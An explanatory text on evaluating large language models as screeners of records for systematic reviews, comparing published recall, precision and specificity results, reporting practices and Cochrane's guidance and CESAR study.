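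| Which threshold is best if a missed study is as bad as k needless inclusions? | Total weighted cost, for several values of k |
| Would we do better to exclude or include everything? | Total cost divided by the cost of the better trivial screener |
| Are the decisions better than chance? | MCC, on its scale from −1 to 1 |
| Would the missed studies change the review's findings? | The review's analysis, repeated without them |

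## What published tests show about recall and precision

Published tests of LLM screening seem to contradict each other. Some models keep nearly every relevant record and let most of the irrelevant ones through. Others, often newer and more capable, miss about half of the relevant records. The results differ partly because some models and prompts are stricter than others, and partly because of the reviews and labels researchers test them on.

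### Medical reviews

Early tests in medicine showed high recall but low specificity. Tran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo screen 22,666 records from five reviews. According to Huotala and colleagues' summary, the model kept 97.1% of the relevant records but excluded only 37.7% of the irrelevant ones. The summary also gives a 65% reduction in workload, which must come from a different setting or definition, because a screener with these rates can exclude at most about 38% of the records.

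Two studies from 2024 in the same summary, by Matsui and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, tested GPT-4 as well:

| Study | Model | Records | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran, five reviews | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22,666 | 97.1% | 37.7% |
| Matsui, first review | GPT-3.5 | 1,381 | 90.0% | 70.9% |
| Matsui, first review | GPT-4 | 1,381 | 80.6% | 99.6% |
| Matsui, second review | GPT-3.5 | 3,146 | 95.8% | 11.6% |
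| Matsui, second review | GPT-4 | 3,146 | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Guo, six reviews | GPT-4 | about 24,000 | 76% | 91% |

In both of Matsui's reviews, GPT-4, the more capable model, had recall 8 or 9 points lower than GPT-3.5's. Its specificity was 29 points higher in one review and 74 points higher in the other. GPT-4 was clearly better at distinguishing relevant records from irrelevant ones, but its default answers were worse than GPT-3.5's for a team that can't accept 80% recall.

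The table also shows why a meta-analysis of screening accuracy can mislead. Weighting the three GPT-3.5 results equally gives an average recall of 94% and specificity of 40%. Those averages would be of little use to a team planning a new review, because specificity in Matsui's two reviews was 11.6% and 70.9%. At 11.6%, people would still have to read almost everything. Pooling also mixes prompts that favour inclusion with prompts that don't.

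Results from later medical studies conflict just as much. According to the same summary, Sujau and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o on 2,905 records about diseases that spread from animals to people, and cut screening work by at least 70% at 95% recall. Qiu and colleagues (2026) adjusted their method on one study before validating it on two others, and report 100% recall with 85.6% to 93% specificity. But Behrouzian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews and found recall of only 32% to 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall on the same abstracts ranged from 18% to 92%.

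Józwiak and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on the 100 records their models had disagreed on most. Optimizing the prompt raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model, and Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 91% accuracy. Testing on disputed records is useful for improving a prompt, but it doesn't show how well a model would screen an ordinary search.

### A benchmark of 24 software-engineering reviews

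*SESR-Eval*, the benchmark from the 9,695-record example in the previous section, is a broader test than most of these studies. Its developers searched the research files of 169 published software engineering reviews and found usable title-and-abstract screening decisions for 24. After they dropped 5,418 records without abstracts, 34,528 remained, 12% of them relevant.

Nine models each gave every record a yes-or-no decision, a probability and a rating from 1 to 7. The table shows the yes-or-no decisions, with every record counted equally.

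| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 52% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42% | 56% |

*SESR-Eval* sets a goal of at least 95% recall with a precision of around 50%, for a workflow in which a researcher checks everything the model keeps. None of the models came close to meeting it. At this prevalence, the goal requires a specificity of about 87%. GPT-4o nearly reached that, at about 86%, but kept only 66% of the relevant records.

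Using the ratings might have recovered some of the lost records. A cut-off at the lowest rating kept every record, giving 100% recall and 12% precision. As the cut-off rose to the highest rating, recall fell to 23% and precision rose to 50%. The developers conclude from this curve that they can't reach their goal with current models at any cut-off.

The curve doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it averages all nine models, including two small ones that kept far too many abstracts. GPT-4.1 mini's plain yes-or-no answers had 60% precision at 43% recall, both higher than at the strictest point on the averaged curve. The developers would need a separate curve for each model to show that no cut-off reaches the goal for any of them.

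The goal is much harder to reach in some reviews than in others. In seven of the 24, more than half of the records are relevant, so a program that kept everything would have perfect recall and over 50% precision. In the review with the smallest share of relevant records, about 1 in 100, reaching the goal requires a specificity of 99%. *SESR-Eval* also lists five reviews in which F1 was highest with the cutoff at the lowest ratings. More than half of the records in each of these reviews are relevant, so keeping almost everything gives a good F1.

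Results varied more between reviews than between models. Huotala and colleagues pooled the decisions of the seven larger models with those of two newer ones. The share of relevant records missed ranged from 18% in a review of machine learning for predicting software defects to 85% in a review of minimum viable products, the basic first versions that companies release to test an idea. Across the nine models, the share missed ranged from 34% to 58%.

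### Eight newer models

In a follow-up published in October 2026, Huotala and colleagues tested eight more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to see whether newer models had improved. Running all eight on every record would have cost an estimated $6,500, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus screened the full set. DeepSeek missed 53% of the relevant records and Qwen missed 48%, while GPT-4o had missed 34%.

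All eight screened a 5% sample of 1,726 records. The table counts every record in the sample equally.

| Model | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 67% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 61% | 0.42 |
| GLM 5.1 | 33% | 71% | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42% | 62% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 57% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 60% | 0.39 |
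| Grok 4.20 Beta | 40% | 58% | 0.38 |
| Average of the eight | 41% | 64% | 0.41 |
| Average of seven older models | 51% | 58% | 0.43 |

From the older models to the newer ones, the average MCC rose from 0.347 to 0.365 when each review counted equally, but fell from 0.433 to 0.412 when each record did. Neither change means much, because the sample has as few as 19 records from some reviews and the 95% interval for a single model's MCC is about 0.1 wide or more. The fall in recall was larger. The older models missed 49% of the relevant records on average, and the newer ones missed 59%.

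Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress in screening has largely stalled. The strength of that conclusion depends on how the prompt was worded and how the study turned answers into decisions. They used the original benchmark's prompt, under which the model was to answer "true" if relevance was "clearly met". A cautious reader would answer "false" whenever an abstract left out a required detail. At this stage, Cochrane asks whether a record *could* meet the criteria, which is a much more lenient test.

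The prompt did not encourage inclusion, and the comparison used the models' yes-or-no decisions without tuning a cut-off. The drop in recall therefore shows that newer models apply this wording more strictly, but not necessarily that they understand abstracts less well. A better test would compare the models' specificity at the same recall, using the probabilities already requested in the prompt. Huotala and colleagues list probability thresholds as future work.

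Six of the eight models ran at low reasoning effort, so the team treats those models' results as a lower bound. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at high effort and Qwen at medium, and neither did noticeably better, but two models are too few to show whether more reasoning would help the others.

Computing the decision from separate judgments on each criterion made screening even stricter. Huotala and colleagues removed the overall decision from the output, clarified the instructions and combined the judgments using each review's own logical rule. Average recall fell from 41% to 38%, and average precision fell from 64% to 62%.

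### Epidemiology and a review of review automation

A system for epidemiology seems at first to have done much better. In *AgentSLR*, Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) automated reviews of diseases with epidemic potential, such as Ebola and Lassa fever, and compared the results with experts' decisions for seven of the diseases. They report a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.72 for abstract screening with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

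These figures probably aren't precision and recall in the usual sense. F1 always lies between precision and recall, but for one virus the table lists DeepSeek-V3.2 with an F1 of 0.53, below both its precision (0.81) and its recall (0.54). This can happen if each figure averages two values, one for relevant records and one for irrelevant ones. The reported "recall" would then be balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

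If so, the ordinary measures can be calculated from the averages. In the four reviews with published counts, about 12% of records went on to full-text reading. At that prevalence, averages of 0.79 and 0.72 correspond to a recall of about 47%, a precision of about 65% and a specificity of about 96%. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.5 kept a little over half of the relevant records, and GPT-5.2 kept less than a quarter. The system's results would then be similar to those in software engineering.

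Padarha and colleagues also measured how much evidence is lost at the abstract stage. When gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts and then full texts, the reported recall was 0.81. It rose to 0.89 when the model skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, and to 0.92 when people screened the abstracts instead. If these are also two-class averages, ordinary recall was at least 62%, 78% and 84%. Screening every full text took 2.3 times as long and raised the cost of converting the papers to text from about $37 to $303. That may be worthwhile to avoid losing studies, but it works only if the team can obtain the papers.

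*SciLitBench*, published in September 2026, found much higher recall. It tested 22 open models on screening records for a single review about automating literature reviews. The most lenient of the voting rules described earlier missed no relevant records in the labelled set and excluded roughly 93% of the irrelevant ones. In a separate run on 1,000 papers, Llama 3.3 70B alone kept 97.6% of the relevant papers at the abstract stage.

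Choosing the voting rules on the same labelled records used to test them inflated the results, but the gap between these results and those from software engineering is too large for this to explain it fully.

### How much strictness explains

One way to compare these tests is to separate how strictly a screener judges from how well it tells relevant and irrelevant records apart. Suppose its underlying scores for the two kinds of record form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

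distance = z(recall) + z(specificity)

z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. Moving the threshold changes recall and specificity but leaves this distance the same. The table applies the formula to four of the published results, including GPT-4o's on the 23 Cochrane reviews discussed earlier.

| Reviews | Model | Recall | Specificity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
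| Five medical reviews (Tran) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.1% | 37.7% | 1.6 |
| 24 software-engineering reviews | GPT-4o | 66% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Six clinical reviews (Guo) | GPT-4 | 76% | 91% | 2.0 |
| 23 Cochrane reviews | GPT-4o | 90.4% | 94.9% | 2.9 |

The distances in the first two results are almost the same. Much of the apparent conflict between the two tests arises because GPT-3.5 screened the medical records leniently and GPT-4o screened the software records strictly.

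GPT-4o had both higher recall and higher specificity on the Cochrane reviews than in the other test. Changing the threshold can't improve both at once, so either the prompt was better or the task was easier.

The calculation also gives some support to the claim that progress on this benchmark has stalled. On the 5% sample, the distance averages about 1.3 for both older and newer models, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reaches about 1.5. At that distance, 95% recall would come with a specificity of about 44% and a precision of about 19% on the full benchmark. Tuning the cut-off would therefore recover most of the missing records, but these models' precision would probably still be well below 50%.

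These estimates are rough because real scores often bunch together instead of forming bell curves, and because pooling easy and hard reviews shrinks the apparent distance. They still suggest that a more lenient prompt would fix the low recall in software engineering only by adding a lot of reading.

Models can meet the goal of 95% recall and 50% precision on some reviews. In the tests of the *TiAb Review Plugin* described earlier, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview met it on the records about animal models of depression. Those tests also included models newer than the ones in the follow-up. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was stricter than its predecessor at the same threshold, as the newer models were in software engineering. Lowering the threshold recovered the lost recall.

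### Criteria that models cannot apply

The review of minimum viable products shows how a badly worded criterion can ruin a test. One of its inclusion criteria required that papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related" products, which, read literally, excludes the software papers the review was about. Models barely agreed on how to apply it, scoring 0.065 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their overall decisions on this review were slightly worse than chance.

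Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven reviews on which the models had done badly. They spelled out abbreviations, split criteria that combined several conditions, turned negatives into positive statements and looked up what vague terms meant. They also deleted criteria that no abstract could settle, such as the year of publication. The eight newer models then rescreened the 448 records sampled from those reviews.

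The rewriting helped only a little, reducing the average number of relevant records missed from 95 to 89, out of about 107. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 95 to 74. Average MCC barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11. In the review of minimum viable products, the reversed criterion made sense after the rewriting and agreement on it rose to 0.75, but recall rose only from 1% to 9%.

The paper's main example of splitting a criterion supports the practice less clearly than the paper claims. A review of software prototypes had one exclusion criterion covering papers without a methodological perspective, papers not in English and a few other cases. Once the team split off the language condition, the models agreed on it perfectly. Agreement on the remaining condition, about methodology, fell from 0.475 to 0.416, so the split isolated the difficult judgment without making it easier.

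*SciLitBench* found a larger effect from stating the criteria in the prompt. Asking whether the abstract met explicit inclusion criteria, instead of asking a generic question about relevance, raised average F2 by 17%. Requiring the model to reason about exclusion as well brought the gain to 28.8%. The software-engineering prompts already contained each review's criteria, so the small gains from rewriting them are consistent with these results.

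### Labels from different sources and stages

*SciLitBench* may also be easier because its labels match its criteria closely. The same researchers designed the review, wrote the criteria and labelled the records. When they relabelled 250 records 8 to 12 weeks later, 99.6% of their decisions were the same, so they applied their own rules consistently, but another team might not have agreed with them.

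*SESR-Eval* reconstructed the original reviewers' decisions from their published files, so its labels may contain those reviewers' mistakes. Huotala and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewers may have used more than the title and abstract for some decisions. Four reviews look particularly odd because more than half of their records are labelled relevant, but the models kept only 15% to 26% of those. These reviews contain about a fifth of the benchmark's relevant records and about a third of the relevant records the models missed. Without them, average recall for the seven larger models and the two newer ones would rise from about 52% to 61%. Odd labels in a few reviews may therefore explain part of the low recall, but not most of it.

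Other evidence suggests screening itself is hard. In a 2024 study by the same group, GPT-4 found only 42% of the relevant papers for one software-engineering review, but it and GPT-3.5 did about as well as master's students. A 2026 study by Mäntylä and colleagues compared LLMs' decisions on new papers with those of the researchers who wrote the original reviews. The models still performed only modestly, partly because they interpreted key terms differently from the experts. A model works only from the written criteria, without the reviewers' knowledge of what the review is for.

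Results also depend on the stage at which the reference decisions were made, which is why the compact models did much better against final inclusions than against abstract-stage decisions. The Cochrane test used final inclusions too, while the software-engineering benchmark is meant to use abstract-stage decisions.

*SESR-Eval* criticizes studies that rerun a published review's search and count every record outside the review's final list as irrelevant. Databases change, and the method doesn't show at which stage the reviewers rejected a paper. The method probably also makes a test easier, because the relevant records have already passed a full-text check and a fresh search brings in many obviously unsuitable ones. The Cochrane test used this design, which may account for some of GPT-4o's better performance in that test.

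### Prevalence

Prevalence explains some of the differences in precision, but not those in recall. The 5% sample uses the same model decisions as the full benchmark, but 21% of its records are relevant, compared with 12% in the full benchmark. This is because Huotala and colleagues took proportionally more records from the smaller reviews, where relevant records are more common. GPT-4.1 mini's precision is 60% on the full benchmark and 69% on the sample, and GPT-4o's is 40% and 51%. Each model's recall differs by only about two points between the benchmark and the sample.

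Precision in the follow-up's sample therefore isn't directly comparable with precision in the original benchmark, let alone in a typical medical review.

### Answers in the training data

A model's training data may contain a published review and its list of included studies. The model could then identify relevant records from memory, which would make its recall higher in the test than on a new review. Any test on published reviews carries this risk, including those on Cochrane reviews.

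Memorized answers should have raised recall in software engineering, so they can't explain why it was low. The reviews had been public for years, and the benchmark came out in 2025, before the newest models. Huotala and colleagues reason that leaked answers probably had little effect, because the newer models barely improved. That is plausible, but if the newer models also read the prompt more strictly, that could have hidden a small benefit from leakage.

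The high recall on *SciLitBench* is harder to attribute to memorization, because the researchers created its labels for a new review. The models' training data may have included many of the papers, but probably not this review's inclusion decisions. A direct test would run the same model and prompt on reviews published before and after the model's training cutoff, matched for subject and prevalence. If recall dropped on the later reviews, memorization would be a likely cause.

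## Reporting an evaluation so that others can judge it

Some of the puzzles in the previous section arise only because a paper left out information. If the paper on the epidemiology system had reported four counts per disease, readers could have checked whether its "recall" was recall in the usual sense.

A useful report of an LLM screening test needs at least the following:

| What to report | What a reader can't work out without it |
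|---|---|
| All four confusion-matrix counts, for every model, prompt and review | Precision, workload, or the total cost at the reader's own cost ratio |
| The threshold, how the team chose it, and when | Whether recall is a result or a consequence of the choice |
| The full prompt, model version, settings, dates and number of records per request | Whether another team would be running the same screener |
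| Who made the reference decisions, at which stage, and for how many records | Whether a "miss" means a lost study |
| The number of unusable outputs and what happened to them | Whether the results cover the whole search |
| Confidence intervals, if the test used a sample | How far recall could be from the reported value |
| The rule for handing work back to people | What the team will do if the model misses too much |

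The counts matter most because a reader can calculate almost everything else from them. A recall of 95% could come from 19 of 20 relevant records or from 950 of 1,000, and the second result deserves much more trust. Readers can also use counts to spot unusual test sets. Madeyski and colleagues point out that two of the 24 reviews in the software-engineering benchmark contain only included papers. A model can't make a false positive on these reviews, so its precision is 100% if it keeps any paper. Including these two reviews in the average raises precision by 0.05 and F1 by 0.03.

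Even a careful team sometimes can't identify its model exactly. Figalová and colleagues used web interfaces for their gaze review. They recorded the model names as displayed, ran everything between 17 and 24 March 2026, and published their prompts and outputs. The providers didn't disclose the complete model version, so nobody can be sure of reproducing the decisions, but other researchers can recalculate the results from the saved outputs.

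### What 29 papers reported

Madeyski and colleagues surveyed 29 papers on LLM screening, including the 18-model benchmark whose counts they reanalysed. They took papers from two earlier systematic reviews and added others they had found informally.

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reported standard recall | 22 of 29 |
| Reported all four confusion-matrix counts or percentages | 7 of 29 (24%) |
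| Reported confidence intervals, standard errors or standard deviations | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Reported the rate of unusable outputs | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Included the cost of missed studies in claimed workload savings | 0 of 5 |

Another four papers gave enough information to reconstruct the counts, so readers could obtain the full confusion matrix for 11 of the 29. Reconstructing the counts requires recall, specificity and the numbers of relevant and irrelevant records. Percentages alone are enough to calculate MCC, but not to work out how many hours or studies are at stake.

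The most serious finding is in the last row. All five papers that claimed workload savings counted the irrelevant records the model excluded as a benefit but deducted nothing for the relevant records it excluded. By this measure, a program that excludes every record saves the most work. Ten of the 29 papers discussed how the consequences of the two errors differ, so researchers know about the problem but seldom account for it in their calculations.

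The percentages describe a convenience sample, and one researcher extracted the data. They are also becoming dated, since none of the surveyed papers is from 2026. A missing MCC matters much less than missing counts, because anyone can calculate the MCC from the counts.

### Benchmarking and deployment

Madeyski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of study. A benchmarking study usually runs models on finished reviews and asks, "How well do LLMs perform at SR screening?" (SR stands for systematic review.) A deployment study tests a model on a random sample from a review in progress and asks, "Should this LLM be used to screen my SR?" Both kinds need full counts, recall, the rate of unusable outputs, and open prompts and data. They differ in these respects:

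| | Benchmarking | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on lost evidence, fixed in advance | Not needed | Required |
| Rule for handing work back to people | Not needed | Required |
| Confidence intervals | Needed if the study samples records or generalises across reviews | Required |
| Weight on missed studies | Results for several weights | A weight agreed with the review's users |
| Protection against answers in the training data | Documented safeguards, such as using reviews newer than the model | New data from the review in progress |

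A benchmark can therefore help identify which models are worth testing on a particular review, but even a high score isn't enough to justify using a model there.

Madeyski and colleagues give a lower confidence limit above 0.8, which must refer to recall, as an example of an acceptable result for deployment. This standard is modest, because by the one-sided bound used earlier, a model could meet it on a test set with only 14 relevant records if it kept them all. At a prevalence of 1%, finding those 14 would still mean labelling about 1,400 records.

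They also provide a checklist for journals and a template for results tables. Both would improve most papers, but neither has an entry for how the team chose its score threshold or the stage at which people made the reference decisions. A paper could therefore satisfy every item and still have the first two faults below.

### A threshold chosen on the test records

Suppose a team has the 20 relevant records from the earlier tuning example and picks the threshold that keeps 19 of them. If it then reports 95% recall on those records, that figure follows directly from how it chose the threshold. A model that scored records at random would also have 95% recall at the threshold that kept 19 of the 20, and only its low specificity would show that it was useless.

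Choosing the threshold this way gives an average recall of 90.5% on new records, as calculated earlier. The threshold falls short of 95% recall for about 74% of such samples. The reported figure is therefore too high far more often than too low.

Choosing the best of several prompts can also inflate reported recall. A prompt with a true recall of 90% has a 12% chance of keeping all 20 relevant records in a test set. If a team tries ten such prompts and their errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one keeps all 20, which lets the team report perfect recall. Prompts for the same model share errors, so the real chance is between 12% and 73%.

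Three signs suggest that a threshold was chosen and tested on the same records: recall exactly equals the target, the paper describes only one set of labelled records, and it uses words such as "best" or "optimal" for the threshold. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, advise using separate datasets to develop and evaluate prompts. Figalová and colleagues took a weaker precaution by trying their prompt on 28 records only to check that the output was complete and correctly formatted, then later repeating their main analyses without those records.

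A deployment study's fallback rule can also introduce this fault. If a model misses too much evidence, Madeyski and colleagues allow the team either to hand the work to people or to adjust the prompt or model. A team that adjusts the prompt needs a fresh sample for the next test.

### Exclusions that nobody checked

Calculating recall requires counting the relevant records that the screener missed, but a review team normally reads full texts only for records that someone kept. The screener in the running example kept 95 of 100 relevant records. If people check only what it kept, they will find only those 95, and its recall will appear to be 100%. It would also appear to be 100% if the screener had kept only 40 relevant records.

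Using several screeners reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues, 209 records never reached full-text reading because all four screeners whose decisions counted had rejected them. One of the four, the first GPT-5.4 run, found 261 of the 316 known eligible records, a recall of 82.6%. If 1 in 20 of the 209 were also eligible, its recall would be about 80%. If they were eligible as often as the records people checked, its recall would be 66%, but that assumption is surely too pessimistic for records that four screeners had rejected.

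The comparison also favours those four screeners because Gemini 3.1 ran after the team had chosen which full texts to retrieve. If Gemini 3.1 kept an eligible record that the others had all rejected, that record could not count in its favour.

Figalová and colleagues disclose all this and call their measure "operational recall". They calculate precision and specificity only for the 859 records with full-text decisions. Their test also starts after the lead removed 4,160 of 5,291 records by title alone, and they did not measure the accuracy of that step.

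A gap between the number of records screened and the number with a verified decision is the warning sign of a less careful paper. Counting the unverified records as correct exclusions raises the reported specificity and hides any relevant records the model wrongly excluded.

### Failed outputs left out of the count

A model sometimes returns an error, a refusal or an answer that the software can't read. Suppose this happens for 200 of the 10,000 records in the running example, 10 of them relevant. Of the remaining records, the model keeps 86 of 90 relevant ones and 971 of 9,710 irrelevant ones. Its recall depends on what the team does with the failures:

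| Treatment of the 200 failures | Relevant records kept | Recall | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them from the count | 86 of 90 | 95.6% | 971 |
| Count them as exclusions | 86 of 100 | 86.0% | 971 |
| Pass them to people and count them as kept | 96 of 100 | 96.0% | 1,161 |

Dropping the failures gives a recall that meets a 95% target, even though in practice those records would disappear from the review. Passing them on keeps the 10 relevant records but also 190 irrelevant ones. Madeyski and colleagues recommend passing them on, but a report that does this also has to give the failure rate, because a model that failed on every record would have perfect recall.

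A failure rate of 2% is realistic. In three software-engineering datasets that Madeyski and colleagues re-examined, ChatGPT initially produced errors for 1.7% to 2.0% of records. The original researchers resolved all of these errors by trying again. Failures are not always random, however. Gemini, for example, refused to classify abstracts containing certain words.

This fault is easy to spot when a paper gives its counts, because the totals differ between models. In the 18-model benchmark, the counts for one review add up to 4,501 records for some models and 4,496 for others. Readers can also use the counts to check that recall was unaffected. All the models whose counts Madeyski and colleagues print for that review have the same 172 relevant records, so the five missing records were all irrelevant.

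### What Cochrane and its partners ask of authors

In November 2025, four organisations that publish evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement in their four journals. The statement, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), makes review authors responsible for the decision to use AI and for its effect on the review. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity, and people must oversee it.

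Authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, which includes decisions about eligibility. They don't generally need to declare help with spelling or grammar. For each tool, they should report:

- its name, version and dates of use;
- its purpose, the parts of the review it affected and any changes they made to it;
- the evidence that it is sound and suits this particular review, with prompts, outputs, data and code where possible;
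- their own financial and other interests in the tool, and who funded it;
- its limitations and their possible effects.

Authors should make these decisions while writing the protocol, and Flemyng and colleagues provide a template for doing so. The template has a space for describing how the authors validated the tool. A screening team could use that space to state the recall target, the size of the labelled sample and what will happen if the model misses the target, but the template doesn't require any of these.

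The statement sets no numerical recall threshold. It tells authors to consider who will use the review and how much error they can tolerate.

The statement supports RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. RAISE began as one paper in September 2024 and grew to three in 2025. The current guidance doesn't appear to set a threshold either. In 2026 slides for a committee of the US National Academies, Thomas and Hair, who presented the RAISE papers, say the field has no consensus on what performance is acceptable. Cochrane's October 2026 webinar, *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, covered the five-part RAISE checklist for adopting a tool. One part concerns whether the tool performs "sufficiently well".

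For tasks such as drafting text, a person can verify each output, but for screening, Thomas and Hair insist that authors validate the tool within their own review.

### The CESAR study

Cochrane is running its own test of AI tools, called CESAR. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes it as a platform study, a design that medical researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments against one shared control group. CESAR compares every AI tool with the same control, the conventional process in which people do all the work, so researchers can add or drop a tool without starting a new study.

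The study covers 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and tests partial and full automation of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Cochrane chose two tools to start with, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two institutions, has invested in Nested Knowledge, and that he has no personal financial ties to either tool.

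In Cochrane's new AI study, researchers will run the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see how much recall varies. They will also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of the evidence's certainty. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, calls it the first study that aims to quantify those effects. If it succeeds, it will help fill the gap left by the seven human screenings described earlier.

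The CESAR researchers will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for recall is below 95%. They based both limits on Flemyng's survey of 92 people because there was no agreed standard.

These rules determine when to give up on a tool, so passing them doesn't show that it is good enough. A small test is easier to pass because its interval is wider. A tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant records stays in the study because the upper end of its interval is at least 97%, while one that finds 180 of 200 is dropped, despite having the same recall, because its upper end is under 94%. Specificity has a limit only for full-text screening, so a tool that kept every abstract would also pass.

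Tahmasebi and colleagues were still describing the study's design in October 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. According to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, Cochrane planned to finish the study in the second half of 2026 and write it up afterwards.

### Judging a results paragraph

The following paragraph is invented, but each of its weaknesses is common:

> GPT-5.4 and one reviewer each screened 4,000 records for a review of exercise and falls. We checked the full text of every record that either of them kept. At the best threshold, 0.35, the model found 48 of 50 relevant records (recall 96.0%), with an accuracy of 91.2% (n = 3,920). It cut the screening workload by 90%. We recommend it for future reviews.

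The sentence "GPT-5.4 and one reviewer each screened 4,000 records" gives the number of records and the name of the model, but not the prompt, the settings or the date, so another team couldn't repeat the test from it.

Suppose an evaluation checks the full text of every record that either the model or the reviewer kept. Full-text decisions are a good standard, but nobody checked the records that both rejected, so the model's known misses are only the ones that the reviewer caught. If the model kept 48 relevant records and the reviewer caught two that it missed, its measured recall is 48 out of 50, or 96%. If the reviewer caught only half of what the model missed, the model missed four, and its recall was 48 out of 52, or 92%.

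The sentence "At the best threshold, 0.35, the model found 48 of 50 relevant records" doesn't define "best", and the researchers evidently tried several thresholds on these records. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, finding 48 of 50 would support a lower bound on recall of only 88%.

A report that gives "an accuracy of 91.2% (n = 3,920)" for a search of 4,000 records leaves 80 unaccounted for. If those were failed outputs and five were relevant, recall over the whole search would be 48 out of 55, or 87%, rather than 48 out of 50, or 96%. The accuracy is unimpressive, since excluding every record would score 98.7%, but readers can use it to reconstruct the missing counts. An error rate of 8.8% means about 345 errors, of which two were missed relevant records, so about 343 were false positives and precision was about 12%.

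In the claim "It cut the screening workload by 90%", the 90% is only the share of records that the model excluded. The reviewer still read all 4,000 abstracts, and the paragraph containing the claim omits what role the model would have in practice. If the model were the sole screener, it would send 343 irrelevant records to full-text assessment. At 14 minutes each, those would take 80 hours, while one person could read all 4,000 abstracts in 67 hours, though a person would also pass some irrelevant records. The 90% also doesn't account for the studies the model missed.

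Results from one review can't support a recommendation to use the model in future reviews. They might justify testing it on a labelled sample from the next review, provided that the team first sets a limit on how much relevant evidence the model may miss and has people available to do the screening if the model exceeds that limit.
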